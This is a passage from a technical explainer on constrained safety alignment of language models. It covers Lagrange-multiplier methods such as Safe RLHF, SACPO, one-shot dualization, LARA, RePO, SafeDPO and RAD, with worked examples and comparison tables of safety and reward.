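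They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more favored one aim to the detriment of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the learned multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to λ* leads to the same policy as the learned multiplier, so the gap may arise because the tested weights were too widely spaced or because training stopped short of the optimum.

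*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a multi-modal version, updates the multiplier by

log λ ← log λ + (step size) × λ × (excess cost).

This keeps λ positive, but λ changes slowly when it is small. With a step size of 0.1 and an excess cost of 1, a λ of 1 rises by about 0.105, while a λ of 0.1 rises by only about 0.001. The method also divides the combined training loss by 1 + λ, so a large λ does not produce huge updates.

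Two methods from 2026 aim to make this kind of training more stable. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, add the predictive updates that damped the robot's cycles. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) extends GRPO, which standardises each response's score against those of other responses to the same prompt. When reward and cost are merged before standardising, raising one multiplier also shrinks the weight on every other term. For example, if reward and cost are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 3, doubling the cost multiplier λ from 1 to 2 cuts the weight on reward from 0.32 to 0.16, while the weight on cost barely rises. Standardising each score before merging made the multipliers more stable.

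### Preference training: Z cancels

Taking logarithms of the formula for π_λ gives

r(x,y) − λc(x,y) = β log [π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z_λ(x).

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response, so Z cancels when we subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train a language model on pairs of responses, with no reinforcement learning. It adjusts the model until the differences in β log(π/π_ref) predict which response people prefer.

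To include cost, a developer can label the pairs with the combined score r − λc or train in two stages. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran et al., 2024) presents a two-stage method called SACPO. Because exp((r − λc)/β) equals exp(r/β) × exp(−λc/β), the developer can first train the model for helpfulness, then use the result as the reference model when training for safety. The second stage accounts for λ by setting the strength of the KL penalty to β/λ.

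Both versions need a value for λ. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) learns it by alternating between preference training and updates to λ, which requires retraining the language model for each new value.

### Estimating λ before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid this repetition by finding λ* first. The maximum of the regularised objective is β log Z, so the dual function is

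D(λ) = β × (average of log Z_λ(x) over prompts) + λb.

In the locked-door example, with β = 1 and b = 0, this is log Z. Of the three λ values in the table, 0.637 gives the smallest Z and is the one that meets the limit. CVPO's minimum also falls at the λ that meets the limit.

Z is also the average of exp([r − λc]/β) over responses from the original model, so the developer can estimate it by sampling responses. Huang and colleagues drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them once, and reused the scores for every λ and every limit. They then trained the language model once by DPO, on pairs labelled with the combined score.

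Their limit is relative, requiring the new model to be safer than the original by a chosen margin. The safety scores therefore don't need a meaningful zero, because any constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels. Instead of using score models, a second version trains one model on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences, and uses their log-ratios to π_ref as the scores. It did slightly worse, mainly because those log-ratios measured the preferences imperfectly.

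In tests on Alpaca-7B with eight margins, the sampled responses predicted the safety of the trained models well, and the models nearly met their limits. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable λ, but with fewer than 100 responses per prompt the estimate was too high, especially for strict limits. This is probably because small samples often miss rare safe responses, which makes safety look harder to achieve than it is.

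*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) skips training the language model as well. Its method, LARA, finds λ by binary search on sampled responses. For each new prompt, LARA can then sample N responses from the original model and return the one with the highest r − λc. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, this best-of-N selection behaves like the optimal policy whose KL divergence from the original model is at most log N.

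Best-of-N selection matches the softmax formula only if N suits β. In the locked-door example, λ = 0.637 gives an average cost of zero under the softmax formula, but best-of-8 selection with the same λ gives −0.83, because it nearly always picks the careful advice. LARA's bound on the error in λ is also too loose to be useful. With scores between −1 and 1, β = 1 and a search up to λ = 2, one of the bound's terms falls below 1 only with more than six billion responses per prompt.

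In experiments on two 3-billion-parameter models, the calibrated λ was close to the smallest value that met the limit. Among the methods that leave the model unchanged, Best-of-N best balanced helpfulness and safety, but Safe RLHF did better. Changing λ made little difference when the responses were judged by GPT-4o-mini rather than by the reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Another possible explanation is that λ mostly changes features of the responses that only the cost models detect.

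### When very safe answers pay for harmful ones

At λ = 0.637, the model in the locked-door example meets its limit exactly but still gives the full instructions 36% of the time, because the negative costs of its safe answers offset the positive costs of the harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5, so the average is safe although the second response is not. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to be safe, but settled for a safe average because the stricter limit was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

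Rectified policy optimization (RePO), introduced by Peng and colleagues, replaces the cost c with max(0, c), so only harmful responses affect the penalty. In each batch, safe responses contribute only a reward update, while harmful ones contribute an update that combines reward with cost weighted by λ. The rectified cost is never negative and its limit is zero, so λ can only rise, and Peng and colleagues cap it.

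Rectifying the cost also removes an incentive to refuse. The ordinary cost gives a refusal a bonus for being safer than careful advice. In the locked-door example, reducing the probability of giving instructions to 1% requires λ ≈ 1.88 with the ordinary cost, and the model then refuses 37% of the time. With the rectified cost, it requires λ ≈ 3, and the model refuses only 8% of the time.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on two models. The table shows the change in average reward, the average cost, and the share of responses that the cost model and GPT-4 classified as safe.

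| Model and method | Reward | Cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, original | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B, original | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

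Safe RLHF's average cost on Alpaca-7B is far below zero, yet the cost model classifies 9% of its responses as harmful, which supports the objection. SACPO's result on Llama shows a different problem, because its average cost is above zero. The cost model used to evaluate the responses was also used to train RePO, so the GPT-4 column is the better test. RePO also does better in that column, but more than a quarter of its responses are still rated unsafe.

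If no harmful response is acceptable, the ideal policy is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), restricted to safe responses and renormalised. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims for this strict safety without a reward or cost model. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, SafeDPO reverses the preference in each pair where people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, then applies DPO with an added safety margin. Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety, with a more conservative model as the trade-off, and *Every Sample Counts* (2026) found that SafeDPO severely damaged the ability to follow instructions.

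A third answer to the objection is to constrain the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ranks the costs of the new and original models' responses from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. Its method, RAD, requires the total improvement to reach a set amount, and the developer can give the most harmful ranks more weight. However, the total counts only improvements, so if all ranks have equal weight and the required amount is 10, a model could lower the costs of its safer half by 20, raise those of its more harmful half, and still pass.

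The results suggest the weighting matters. On a three-billion-parameter model, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, 92% of RAD's with equal weights, and 97% for a version of RAD that weights only the most harmful ranks. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged that last version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, with ties on the rest. It judged RAD with equal weights less harmful than Safe RLHF on 38% and more harmful on 40%. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.
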